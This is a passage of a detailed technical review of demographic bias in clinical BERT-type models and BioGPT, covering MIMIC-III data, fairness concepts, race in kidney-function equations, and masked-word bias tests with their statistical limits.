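# Demographic bias in clinical language models: evidence from BERT variants and BioGPT

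## The models and the medical text they learn from

Clinical language models are language models trained further on hospital notes, while biomedical language models are trained on medical papers. Both turn free text into a form that a program can search, sort or use for prediction. Hospital notes record patients' demographics as well as their illnesses, so a model can learn to predict differently based on a patient's sex, race, age or insurance. Demographic bias is an unwarranted difference between patient groups in what a model predicts or how well it predicts. Much of the research on this bias concerns a few small models released between 2018 and 2022: BERT, SciBERT, BioBERT, Bio-ClinicalBERT, Clinical-Longformer and BioGPT.

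### Pretraining, fine-tuning and embeddings

Engineers usually build such a model in two stages, which *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described for the Google model of that name. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a large body of ordinary text. This requires no labeling, because the text itself contains the answers. In fine-tuning, engineers add a small output layer to the pretrained model and train all of it again on labeled examples of one task, such as notes marked with whether the patient died. Pretraining takes days or weeks, while fine-tuning BERT took at most an hour per task on a single cloud processor. A few groups therefore pretrain and release models, and many others download and fine-tune them, inheriting any bias the models already have.

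A program first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model then represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in the standard BERT). Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. BERT also recomputes the embedding for each sentence, so "discharge" has one embedding in a sentence about a patient going home and another in a sentence about a wound.

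Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, compared the nearest neighbors of some words before and after training on hospital notes. In a model trained on medical papers, "discharge" was closest to "admission," "wave" and "sight." After training on notes, all its nearest neighbors related to hospital routine. The neighbors of "glucose" changed from "insulin," "exhaustion" and "dioxide" to "potassium," "sodium" and "sugar," a grouping much like that on a laboratory report. The same process can also place a disease closer to words for men than to words for women.

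Some researchers freeze the pretrained model instead of fine-tuning it, and train only a separate classifier on its embeddings. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) tried both methods in *SciBERT* and found that fine-tuning their own model improved F1 by 3.25 points on average. (F1 combines the share of a model's findings that are right with the share of true items it finds, and papers report it on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.) In *Hurtful Words*, an early study of bias in a clinical BERT model, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) froze their model because fine-tuning would have altered the representations they wanted to examine. Freezing tests the effects of pretraining more directly, but a hospital seeking the best accuracy would more likely fine-tune, and its model might not show the same differences between groups.

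### Hidden words and next words

BERT is a masked language model. During pretraining, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't use the marker for all of them because the marker never appears when the model is in use.

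BioGPT is an autoregressive model, meaning it predicts each token from the tokens before it. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022) built it because BERT-type models are poor at generating text.

*Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models* (Kim, Kim and Johnson, 2023) includes the test sentence "A woman is diagnosed with pneumonia." If the disease is hidden, BERT receives "A woman is diagnosed with ____" and gives each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. Training adjusts the model so that the probability of "pneumonia" rises. A researcher can also hide the patient instead, as in "A ____ is diagnosed with pneumonia." Because BERT also uses the words to the right of the gap, the disease still affects the prediction, and the researcher can measure how strongly the model associates pneumonia with a woman or a man.

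BioGPT works through the sentence from left to right. The probability of the whole is a product of steps:

P(sentence) = P(A) × P(woman | A) × P(is | A woman) × … × P(pneumonia | A woman is diagnosed with)

Pretraining raises the logarithm of this product across all the training text. In "A woman is diagnosed with pneumonia," the probability of "woman" depends only on "A," so the disease has no influence on it. BioGPT cannot fill in a blank using the words on both sides, as BERT does. A researcher can instead compare the probability of "pneumonia" after "A woman is diagnosed with" and after "A man is diagnosed with," or reword the sentence so that the disease comes first. *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* (Gray and Wu, 2025), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, points out that left-to-right processing may also change how bias shows up in the embeddings.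 Scores from BioGPT and BERT are therefore hard to compare directly.

Neither training objective measures fairness or medical truth. If the training text mentions men more often than women alongside heart disease, the model predicts that text better by giving "man" a higher probability there. This is true whether the pattern comes from biology, from who reached the hospital or from how doctors write.

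### Six models and their ancestry

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) created BioBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on text from PubMed, the main search engine for biomedical papers. They kept BERT's vocabulary, which breaks "immunoglobulin" into seven fragments. Beltagy and colleagues built a new vocabulary for SciBERT from scientific papers, and it shares only 42% of its tokens with BERT's. Vocabulary affects fill-in-the-blank tests because a model can fill a single gap only with a word that its vocabulary contains whole.

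Alsentzer and colleagues then created Bio-ClinicalBERT by training BioBERT further on notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. On a test of whether one clinical sentence follows from another, Bio-ClinicalBERT got 82.7% right, compared with 80.8% for BioBERT and 77.6% for BERT.

BERT accepts only 512 tokens at a time, but discharge summaries in MIMIC-III average 1,435 words (Li, Wehbe and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird*). Users of BERT-type models therefore have to truncate a long note or split it and combine the predictions. Clinical-Longformer accepts 4,096 tokens. It saves memory by relating most tokens only to their neighbors, whereas BERT relates every token to every other.

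| Model | Starting point | Text used in its own pretraining | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and books (0.8 billion) | Devlin and colleagues |
| SciBERT | None; BERT's design | 1.14 million full papers, 82% biomedical and 18% computer science | Beltagy and colleagues |
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts (4.5 billion words); in some versions also full articles (13.5 billion) | Lee and colleagues |
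| Bio-ClinicalBERT | BioBERT | About 2 million MIMIC-III notes | Alsentzer and colleagues |
| Clinical-Longformer | Longformer, a general model for long texts | About 2 million MIMIC-III notes | Li and colleagues |
| BioGPT | None; GPT-2's design | Titles and abstracts of 15 million PubMed papers | Luo and colleagues |

Bio-ClinicalBERT was trained first on encyclopedia articles and books, then on research papers, and finally on hospital notes. An association found in the model could come from any of these sources. The hospital notes do seem to have influenced it. When Kim and colleagues added up each model's scores over a set of sentences about women, the top diagnosis was malaria for BioBERT and pneumonia for Bio-ClinicalBERT. This fits the notes' origin in intensive care in Boston, where pneumonia is common and malaria is rare.

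The name "ClinicalBERT" can refer to two different models. Many papers, including Kim and colleagues', use it for the model by Alsentzer and colleagues. Huang and colleagues' ClinicalBERT dates from the same year; *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) cites it for its work on hospital readmission. Zhang and colleagues trained their own clinical BERT from SciBERT, so their results do not describe Bio-ClinicalBERT itself, though both models learned from MIMIC-III.

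### MIMIC-III and its patients

MIMIC-III comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that it covers 38,597 adults admitted to intensive care between 2001 and 2012, plus 7,870 newborns. It holds measurements, prescriptions, billing codes and about 2 million notes, including nursing notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. Researchers get access by completing a course on protecting research subjects and signing a data use agreement. Few hospitals share notes on such terms, which largely explains why so many models were trained on MIMIC-III.

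These patients are old and very sick. The median adult is 65.8 years old, and 11.5% of adult admissions end in death in the hospital. Men account for 55.9% of adult stays overall, 65.5% in the heart surgery recovery unit, and 51.6% in the medical intensive care unit. Text about heart surgery is therefore disproportionately about men before any model is trained on it.

Zhang and colleagues give a fuller breakdown for the 15,892 records they used to predict death in the hospital. Of these, 55.3% belong to men, 80.9% to white patients, 83.3% to English speakers and 58.4% to patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. About 3,000 records belong to patients not listed as white. At the cohort's overall death rate of 13.2%, those records would include about 400 deaths, divided among several racial groups and between training and test data. Alsentzer and colleagues also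 name reliance on a single hospital as a limitation of their model, since care practices differ between institutions.

The database's makers removed names, addresses, telephone numbers and real dates before releasing the data. They kept sex, race and age, though the ages of patients over 89 appear as more than 300.

In the notes, demographic words tend to appear close to the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues adapted test sentences from real notes, and a typical one reads "this is a 50 yo ____ with a hx of heroin addiction," where "yo" means "year-old," "hx" means "history," and the blank holds the word for the patient's sex. Race can appear as an adjective in a similar position or in an account of behavior, as in "____ pt became belligerent and violent," where "pt" means "patient." Pronouns then repeat the patient's sex throughout the note. A masked model trained on such text repeatedly predicts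 sex words from nearby diseases, and diseases from nearby sex words. Insurance and language are also recorded in the hospital's administrative tables, which researchers can link to the notes. Without the explicit words, the notes would still differ by patient race in less obvious ways.

Demographic words in PubMed abstracts mostly describe study samples and disease rates, and rarely individual patients. BioGPT was trained on this kind of text and not on hospital notes.

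### What the models do, and where small ones remain in use

One common task is predicting what will happen to a patient. Zhang and colleagues predicted death from notes written in the first 48 hours of intensive care, and Li and colleagues predicted acute kidney injury from the first 24. Another task is diagnosis, in which a classifier identifies which of 25 disease groups apply to a patient based on their notes. A third is extracting facts, such as the drugs, tests and symptoms that a note mentions. BioGPT's tasks are closer to research. It extracts statements about which drug acts on which protein and answers yes-or-no questions about abstracts.

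All these models are tiny by 2026 standards. The standard BERT has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and BioGPT has 347 million, while large general models have many billions. Small models persist partly because they are cheap to run. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) adds that small models also work alongside large ones, for example by finding the documents a large model uses to compose an answer. *PRISM-Consult* (2025) argues for small specialist models that people can audit, because vocabulary and labeling differ between specialties such as cardiology and psychiatry.

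Large models can be more or less accurate than BERT models, depending on whether they have had task-specific training. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) had models label medical facts in Japanese case reports using 113 categories. Two fine-tuned BERT models had F1 scores of 0.836 and 0.841, while large models given only instructions scored at most 0.337. After fine-tuning on the same data, every large model with at least 13 billion parameters outscored both BERT models, with scores from 0.882 to 0.914. The study tested only models with downloadable weights, so it doesn't show how well the strongest commercial systems would do from instructions alone.

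Small models can also do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Bridging the Domain Divide* (2026), fine-tuned small models labeled the sections of notes better than large models when the notes resembled their training data, but struggled with notes from obstetrics.

Researchers also still use the older models to make predictions from notes. *COPE* (2025) compared ClinicalBERT with GPT-4.1 and a system built on an 8-billion-parameter model in predicting stroke patients' outcomes. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT to predict death and found that some of its internal features responded to note formatting or traces of de-identification, which have nothing to do with the patient's condition.

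Newer small models have begun to replace the old ones, but they still depend on data from Boston. Sounack and colleagues trained BioClinical ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens, on 20 clinical datasets from several countries to end the reliance on a single hospital. By their own token counts, however, more than 97% of the clinical text comes from MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston medical center as MIMIC-III but is much larger, with about 365,000 patients according to *M3*, a paper on querying the dataset through chat models.

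## When a difference between patient groups counts as bias

Patient groups differ in the diseases they get, so a model that made the same predictions for everyone would often be wrong. Alzheimer's disease, for example, is far more common at 80 than at 50, and a model that ignored age would serve both ages badly. Calling a difference demographic bias therefore requires a judgment that it is unwarranted. In *No Fair Lunch*, a paper on medical imaging, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) suggest a rough test, which is whether the difference would remain if the model were used in a health system free of bias. The link between age and Alzheimer's would remain, while a shortage of diagnoses in one group caused by an old labeling policy would disappear.

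To apply the test, a researcher has to know how the difference arose.

### Four sources of difference

Some differences between patient groups are true differences in base rate, meaning how common a condition is in each group. Alzheimer's, for example, is more common in older people. Jones and colleagues argue that a model should use such information, and that forcing it to ignore age would make its predictions worse.

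Other differences come from who was sampled. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups have a skin lesion, and 100 of the lesions in each group are cancerous. Everyone in the first group sees a dermatologist, so 10% of that group's records show cancer. The second group has poorer access to care. All 100 people with cancer see a dermatologist, but only 300 of the other 900 do, so 25% of the records show cancer. A model trained on these records would learn that the second group's lesions are two and a half times as likely to be cancerous, though the true risk is the same. The base rates in MIMIC-III likewise describe only patients ill enough for intensive care. The high share of men in its heart surgery unit reflects both how many men have heart disease and which patients doctors sent for surgery.

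Unequal past care or recording can also create a difference, even when the sample is complete. Doctors may diagnose the same illness more readily in one group than in another. They may also diagnose one group later, which, as *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) points out, makes the same disease look more severe in that group's data. Software can create a difference too. Jones and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that labels chest X-rays from radiologists' reports, and labels them less accurately when the report is in Spanish than when it is in English. Any model trained on those labels would inherit the errors.

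Finally, the model can add a difference. It may fit a group poorly because the training data contained few examples of that group, or it may exaggerate a pattern in its training text, an effect researchers call amplification. Jones and colleagues call differences added by the model algorithmic bias. They distinguish it from dataset bias, which even a model that made no errors on its training data would reproduce. A researcher can detect what a model adds by comparing its output with the training data, but separating a true base rate from a skewed sample or a skewed diagnosis requires information from outside the dataset.

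Jones and colleagues give examples in which age predicts Alzheimer's in brain scans, and race may predict biopsy results in skin images because of unequal access to clinics. The recorded rate of disease differs between groups in both datasets, but the rates alone don't show which difference is legitimate. They argue that opposing causal accounts could fit any dataset equally well. The right remedy also depends on which account is correct. Rebalancing the sample can correct for unequal access to a clinic, but if doctors misdiagnosed one group, it only adds more of the same wrong labels.

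### Breast cancer, heart disease and sickle-cell disease

About 99% of people with breast cancer are women, so a model that associates the disease with women reflects a real difference, and some benchmarks give higher scores to models that match the sex ratio. But a classifier that rules out breast cancer in every man could still detect 99% of cases overall, because only about 10 of every 1,000 patients with the disease are men.

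The sex ratio is also the wrong probability for a diagnosis. The 99% is P(woman | breast cancer), the chance that a patient with the disease is a woman. A doctor examining a man with a lump needs P(breast cancer | man, lump). The rarity of the disease in men lowers that probability, but the lump raises it, and a model should not let the patient's sex override the lump. Even so, equal accuracy for men and women might not be possible. Jones and colleagues note that breast cancer appears differently in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, so a scan may be more informative for one sex.

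The base rate of heart disease is itself in doubt, because doctors have under-diagnosed it in women. Suppose that 10% of men and 8% of women have the disease, and that doctors recognize 90% of the cases in men but only 60% of those in women. The recorded rates will then be 9% and 4.8%, so men will seem almost twice as likely to be ill, when the true ratio is 1.25. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would underestimate women's risk, and testing it on held-out records from the same hospital would not reveal the error, because those records would be missing diagnoses in the same way. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, point out that nobody can detect this kind of error from the observed data without knowing how the bias works. Jones and colleagues suggest relabeling the data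 under one consistent policy. For heart disease, that might mean using test results or later heart attacks, which depend less on what a doctor first suspected.

Sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, is more common in Black patients than in white patients in the United States. Its gene spread in regions where malaria was common, including parts of Africa, the Mediterranean, the Middle East and India. Most Black patients don't have the disease, some patients of other races do, and a blood test shows who has it. If a Black patient arrives in severe pain with no history on file, a model could reasonably assign sickle-cell disease a somewhat higher probability than it would for a white patient. Once the test result is in the notes, race adds no information about whether the patient has the disease, and a model that still gives it weight is biased. A model would also be biased if it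 never suggested the test for a white patient with the same symptoms. The difference in base rates justifies using race only while better evidence is missing, and only in proportion to the difference.

### Race in estimates of kidney function

Medicine has already had this argument over a much simpler tool, the formula for estimating kidney function. Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. This is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). The standard US equations used to raise the estimate for Black patients. The 2009 version multiplied it by 1.159, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, so an estimate of 55 became 63.7 if the record listed the patient as Black. Doctors use 60 as a dividing line in diagnosing chronic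 kidney disease, so two patients with the same age, sex and creatinine level could fall on opposite sides of it because of race alone.

The multiplier in the equations came from studies in which Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. Laboratories then applied this average difference to every individual recorded as Black. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports that the equations inflated Black patients' estimates by about 16% to 21%, which could hide severe disease and delay a transplant.

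A new equation without race replaced the 2009 version in 2021. The US transplant network barred its programs from using race-adjusted estimates from July 27, 2022, and in 2023 it began requiring them to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old estimates had delayed (OPTN, 2025). More than 21,000 candidates gained credit for an average of 1.7 more years of waiting, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients*. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Oza adds that other candidates' odds of a transplant did not fall, although one of the study's authors cautioned that a growing supply of kidneys might explain that. The correction helped people who already had regular care the most, because programs need old laboratory results to recalculate waiting times.

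By 2026 race adjustment had lost its official backing in kidney care, but some health systems still had bedside analyzers that they could not easily update from the older equations (McGovern, *From Equation to Equity*, October 2026). In June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several US pharmacy organizations called for the 2021 equation to be used in drug dosing too, where many clinicians still use the Cockcroft-Gault formula. That formula has no term for race, but its developers derived it from 249 white men, so it may fit other patients less well. Outside kidney care, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties abandoning race-based tools, while Oza counts dozens of tools that still use race.

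The 2021 equation, which omits race, still slightly underestimates kidney function in African Americans and slightly overestimates it in others, according to *Impact of race-based and race-free CKD-EPI equations on estimated glomerular filtration rate*, though the gap between groups is smaller than when the equation included race. *When equations disagree* found that up to 29% of patients in its cohort no longer met the criteria for chronic kidney disease under the 2021 equation, which could delay their treatment.

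Removing race from the equation that estimates kidney function can help a patient in one setting and hurt the same patient in another. A lower estimate moves a Black patient up the transplant list, but it may lead an oncologist to reduce the dose of chemotherapy. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues using the records of 340 Black patients in early cancer trials. Dropping the race term from the 2009 equation led to a 61% to 163% increase, depending on the drug, in the number of patients who would be ineligible or need an adjusted dose. For diabetes drugs, by contrast, *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient* found minimal effects from the switch to the 2021 equation.

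The old adjustment matters for clinical language models because they are trained on old notes. Every note in MIMIC-III predates the 2021 equation, so the text may contain race-adjusted estimates and decisions that doctors based on them.

### Harm from descriptions and harm from decisions

Language technology researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as places on a transplant list. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognize that it exists.

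Zhang and colleagues had SciBERT complete a sentence about a "belligerent and violent" patient by filling in where the patient was sent. SciBERT chose the hospital when the sentence described the patient as white or Caucasian, and prison when it described the patient as Black, African or African American. The completion is a representational harm in itself, because it repeats a degrading stereotype about Black patients. It becomes an allocative harm only if the same association changes what a patient receives, for example through a classifier that flags patients as dangerous. The example doesn't establish that the association would affect any such classifier.

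Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Language (Technology) is Power* that researchers often skip this step. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty cited allocative harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Twenty-three gave vague reasons for studying bias, or none. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by the damage a biased embedding might do in a later system, without testing any such system.

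Blodgett and colleagues start from the premise that calling a model's behavior biased means calling it harmful, which is a value judgment. If researchers leave that judgment unstated, two papers can both report "racial bias" while measuring unrelated things, and nobody can tell whether either measure captures the harm that prompted the work. Blodgett and colleagues therefore want each study to state which behavior is harmful, how, to whom and why. They also want researchers to learn from the people affected and to treat representational harms as serious even when no allocative harm follows.

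Some software that rates how offensive tweets are gives higher ratings to tweets with features of African-American English. A paper could report this only as a difference in performance, but a better paper would also explain that a website using the ratings may delete more of these speakers' posts, or that the speakers may feel obliged to change how they write. That explanation identifies who is harmed and makes claims that can be checked.

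One reply is that an early audit can find a problem before anyone knows what harm it will do. This has some force for pretrained models, because the people who release them cannot foresee every use, and evidence of injury would come only after hospitals had built the model into their systems. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, accept a limited version of this view. They divide tests of bias into descriptive tests, which concern facts, normative tests, which concern what ought to happen, and correlation tests, which measure associations without specifying whether the model should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. They consider correlation tests useful to "surface sites for further investigation" but too underspecified to show whether a model treats groups differently when it should.

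"Which sex gets breast cancer more often?" is a descriptive question, and the right answer is women. "Should a man with a breast lump wait longer for a scan than a woman with the same lump?" is normative, and most doctors would say no. The fill-in-the-blank prompt "A ____ is diagnosed with breast cancer" tests only a correlation. A strong preference for "woman" may reflect the epidemiology or a tendency to overlook men, and the score is the same either way. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that more than half were correlation tests and 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

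Zhang and colleagues wrote test sentences about heart disease, diabetes, mental illness, addiction, pain relief, HIV and "do not resuscitate" orders because earlier health research had found biased treatment in these areas. A skewed association in one of these areas is a better reason to suspect bias than one found by testing diseases at random. It still needs a second test, on a task where the result could help or harm a patient.

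### Choosing the comparison

Deciding whether a difference counts as bias still takes judgment when a model is tested on the task itself. Pfohl and colleagues analyzed an ideal model, one that uses all the information in the data about the outcome, under several assumptions about how patient groups differ. Ideal prediction did not guarantee equal performance across groups under any of these assumptions. For instance, if one group has more patients with borderline symptoms, even an ideal model will make more errors in that group. A performance gap is therefore a reason to look for a cause, and equal performance is weak evidence that a model is fair.

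Pfohl and colleagues propose comparing people with similar characteristics across groups. Suppose a model predicts death less accurately for patients on Medicare than for others. A researcher can give more weight to the other patients whose illnesses resemble those of the Medicare patients, then compare the two groups again. If the gap disappears, the mix of illnesses accounts for it. When they tried this on US census data, matching people on their recorded characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in predicting income than of those in predicting enrollment in public health insurance.

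Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can pass a matched comparison. The choice of what to match on can also conceal unfairness. If one group reaches the hospital sicker because its doctors refer patients late, matching on severity at admission hides the effect of the late referrals. Matching on severity is therefore suitable for testing whether the model performs equally well on equally sick patients, but not for testing whether it perpetuates late referral.

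Whether a difference between patient groups counts as bias depends on the standard used to judge it. A model can match the recorded rate of heart disease in women but underestimate the true rate. It can also reproduce the sex ratio of breast cancer and still miss the disease in a man. Anyone who presents a score as evidence of bias therefore has to specify the standard by which the groups should be equal.

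## Fill-in-the-blank tests of BERT models

A masked language model can fill a gap in a sentence about a patient, so researchers can look for demographic bias by comparing the probabilities it assigns to different words. This association measure shows which words the model links before anyone trains it for a clinical task. The test requires few resources and no patient records, but its results depend on how common each word is, which word the researcher hides and how the sentence is worded.

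### The log probability bias score

In "A ____ is diagnosed with diabetes," a model may give "man" a higher probability than "woman" only because "man" is more common in sentences of that kind. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, corrected for this by measuring each word's probability twice. Applied to diabetes, their procedure has four steps:

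1. Write a template with one slot for the person and one for the disease.
2. Hide the person, leave "diabetes" visible, and record the model's probability for "man."
3. Hide both the person and the disease, and record the probability for "man" again. This second figure is the prior, meaning the model's preference for "man" before it has any medical information.
4. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.

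score(man) = log [ P(man | disease visible) / P(man | disease hidden) ]

The score is positive if naming diabetes raises the probability of "man," negative if it lowers the probability, and 0 if it has no effect.

Kurita and colleagues then subtracted one word's score from another's, such as "he" minus "she," and called the difference the log probability bias score. Zhang and colleagues use that name for each word's own score, so readers of their results have to do the subtraction themselves.

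Kurita and colleagues checked the measure against associations that psychologists had already found in people, such as linking men with careers and women with family. It detected a statistically significant association in all five categories they tried, while an older test based on embedding similarity detected none of them in BERT.

They had weaker evidence that the score predicts what a model does in a task. They trained a classifier on BERT's embeddings to decide which person in a passage a pronoun refers to, if any. The more a passage's topic leaned male by their score, the more often the classifier failed to link a female pronoun to anyone. The correlation was 0.207, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

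### The algorithm printed in *Hurtful Words*

Zhang and colleagues used the score to compare SciBERT with the clinical BERT they made by training SciBERT further on MIMIC-III notes. They cite Kurita and colleagues for the method, but the algorithm in their own paper is different.

The printed version of the algorithm first puts the medical word into the sentence. It then records the probability of the word for the patient's sex and labels this the prior, although the medical word is visible and no step hides it. Next it inserts the sex word and records that word's probability again. As written, the algorithm compares the model's probability for "man" when "man" is already in the sentence with its probability when "man" is hidden.

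The published scores don't fit that reading. A BERT model usually gives a high probability to a word it can see, so almost every ratio would be above 1 and almost every score positive. Many of the published scores are negative, the lowest being −1.357. Zhang and colleagues also state in the instructions released with their code that the calculation follows Kurita's procedure. The most likely explanation is an error in the printed algorithm, though anyone who rebuilt the test from the paper alone would get different numbers.

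### Eight medical topics

For diabetes, the clinical BERT scored 0.205 for male words and −0.865 for female words. Assuming natural logarithms, reversing them gives the factors by which naming diabetes changed each probability:

e^0.205 ≈ 1.23 for male words

e^−0.865 ≈ 0.42 for female words

On average, mentioning diabetes raised the probability of male words by about 23% and cut that of female words by about 58%. The ratio of male to female probability rose 2.9-fold.

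These factors don't show which word the model would choose, because dividing by the prior removes the information about which word is more likely. If the model gave male and female words 30% each with the disease hidden, naming diabetes would move them to about 37% and 13%. If it started with 20% for male words and 60% for female words, both would end at about 25%. Zhang and colleagues write that training on notes shifted the model to predicting male pronouns almost exclusively. Their scores support only the narrower claim that, after this training, medical contexts push the model toward male words.

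They ran the test on eight topics, varying the sentences to cover different clinicians' shorthand. The last column below, derived from their scores, shows how far each topic shifted the ratio of male to female words, with 1 meaning no shift.

| Topic | Template sentences | SciBERT (male, female) | Clinical BERT (male, female) | Shift toward male words in clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 2,048 | 0.202, 0.313 | 0.021, −0.515* | 1.7 |
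| Heart disease | 18,000 | 0.204, 0.333* | 0.264, −0.352* | 1.9 |
| Diabetes | 3,600 | 0.100, 0.251 | 0.205, −0.865* | 2.9 |
| "Do not resuscitate" | 256 | 0.070, 0.032 | −0.636, −1.357* | 2.1 |
| Pain relief | 480 | 1.295, 2.127 | −0.077, 0.105 | 0.8 |
| HIV | 3,600 | 0.129, 0.317 | 0.616, −1.247* | 6.4 |
| Hypertension | 10,800 | 0.413, 0.437 | 0.440, −0.402* | 2.3 |
| Mental illness | 9,000 | −0.414, −0.164* | 0.084, −0.263* | 1.4 |

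\* Significant difference between the sexes (p < 0.01).

Zhang and colleagues checked each difference with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the sentences by the size of the gap between their male and female scores, ignoring which score is higher. It then compares the total rank of the sentences that favor men with the total for those that favor women. If sex made no difference, the two totals would be similar. The difference was significant in two topics for SciBERT and in seven for the clinical BERT.

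Statistical significance is a poor guide to effect size in these tests. In SciBERT, heart disease lowered the ratio of male to female words by only 12%, but the result was significant over 18,000 sentences. Pain relief more than halved the ratio, but the result was not significant over 480 sentences. Many of the sentences also seem to be near copies that differ in the patient's age or the abbreviation for a disease, while the ordinary Wilcoxon test treats every sentence as independent. Zhang and colleagues cite a version designed for clustered data but don't explain whether or how they grouped their sentences.

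Zhang and colleagues suggest that the number of significant topics may have risen from two to seven because SciBERT did not recognize some of the conditions before it was trained on notes. Scientific papers rarely contain phrases like "hx of cvd" (a history of cardiovascular disease). But learning the shorthand would not explain the change in direction. SciBERT's scores were higher for female words in seven of the eight topics, and after training on notes they were higher for male words in seven. Training on the notes evidently moved the model toward men, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether it moved further than the notes justified.

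SciBERT completed a sentence about a "belligerent and violent" patient with "hospital" for white patients and "prison" for Black patients. This example illustrates bias but does not measure it. Zhang and colleagues show one sentence with five different words for race, and they report the model's completions without their probabilities, so "prison" may have come first by a wide margin or a tiny one. SciBERT also had not been trained on hospital notes. Measuring the bias would require the probabilities of both words across many differently worded sentences, including sentences about calm patients.

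### Diagnoses for different patients

Kim and colleagues reversed the test by giving the patient's demographic group and leaving the disease blank. They wrote ten prompts, including "[X] is diagnosed with ____," "[X] is looking for treatment for ____" and "[X] is in pain due to ____." They replaced [X] with words for younger or older people, women or men, or one of five racial groups. For each group, they added up each diagnosis's scores across the prompts and ranked the totals.

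They then measured how far two groups' lists of diagnoses agreed:

overlap = 2 × (diagnoses on both lists) / (length of list 1 + length of list 2)

An overlap of 1 means the model predicted the same diagnoses for both groups, and 0 means it predicted none in common. For race, the overlap is the average over all ten pairs of groups.

| Model | Age | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
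| BioBERT | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Clinical-Longformer | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the three medical models are less biased than BERT by sex but more biased by age and race. They also call the associations between illnesses and groups weak, since almost every overlap is above 0.5. The lowest overlap, exactly 0.5, was between BioBERT's lists for Asian and Native Hawaiian patients.

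The top-ranked disease varied more between models than between patient groups. For eight of the nine groups, BioBERT ranked malaria first and Bio-ClinicalBERT ranked pneumonia first. Clinical-Longformer ranked cancer first for every age and sex group and diabetes first for every racial group.

The differences between models are too small to support much of a ranking. For sex, BERT has an overlap of 0.71 and Bio-ClinicalBERT has 0.86. If each list has seven diagnoses, these scores mean sharing five and six of them, so a single diagnosis could account for the gap. The measure also ignores probabilities. A model could list pneumonia for both women and men but assign it ten times the probability for men, and the overlap would not change.

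The racial comparison also uses fewer sentences. Kim and colleagues used three words for each sex but only one term for each racial group, so each sex's list is based on 30 sentences and each racial group's list on 10. Lists based on fewer sentences vary more by chance, which would lower the overlap even in a model with no racial associations. Chance variation can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's overlap was higher for race than for sex.

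Researchers could establish a baseline by comparing the lists for "woman" and "female," which describe the same patients. If those lists also overlapped by 0.9, an overlap of 0.9 between women and men would not be evidence about the effect of sex. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies this reasoning to newer, generative models that read clinical cases. It compares the effects of changing a patient's gender or the style of the text with the effects of harmless paraphrases that alter a similar number of tokens. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and all 5 involved a more colorful writing style rather than a change of gender.

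### Two measures of heart disease that disagree

Kim and colleagues also tested for two patterns found in health research. Doctors tend to judge coronary artery disease less likely in women and younger patients, and women and Black patients are less likely to receive cardiac catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. The prompts were "____ has coronary artery disease" and "____ needs cardiac catheterization," and the negative version of each.

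Their first measure was the raw probability the model gave to the hidden word referring to the patient. Unlike Kurita's score, this measure does not correct for how likely the word was to begin with.

The second measure, pseudo-log-likelihood, keeps the patient visible and tests the rest of the sentence. "A woman has coronary artery disease" and "A man has coronary artery disease" share every word except one. A program hides the first shared word, records the log of the model's probability for it, restores it and moves on to the next:

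pseudo-log-likelihood = log P(A | all other words) + log P(has | all other words) + … + log P(disease | all other words)

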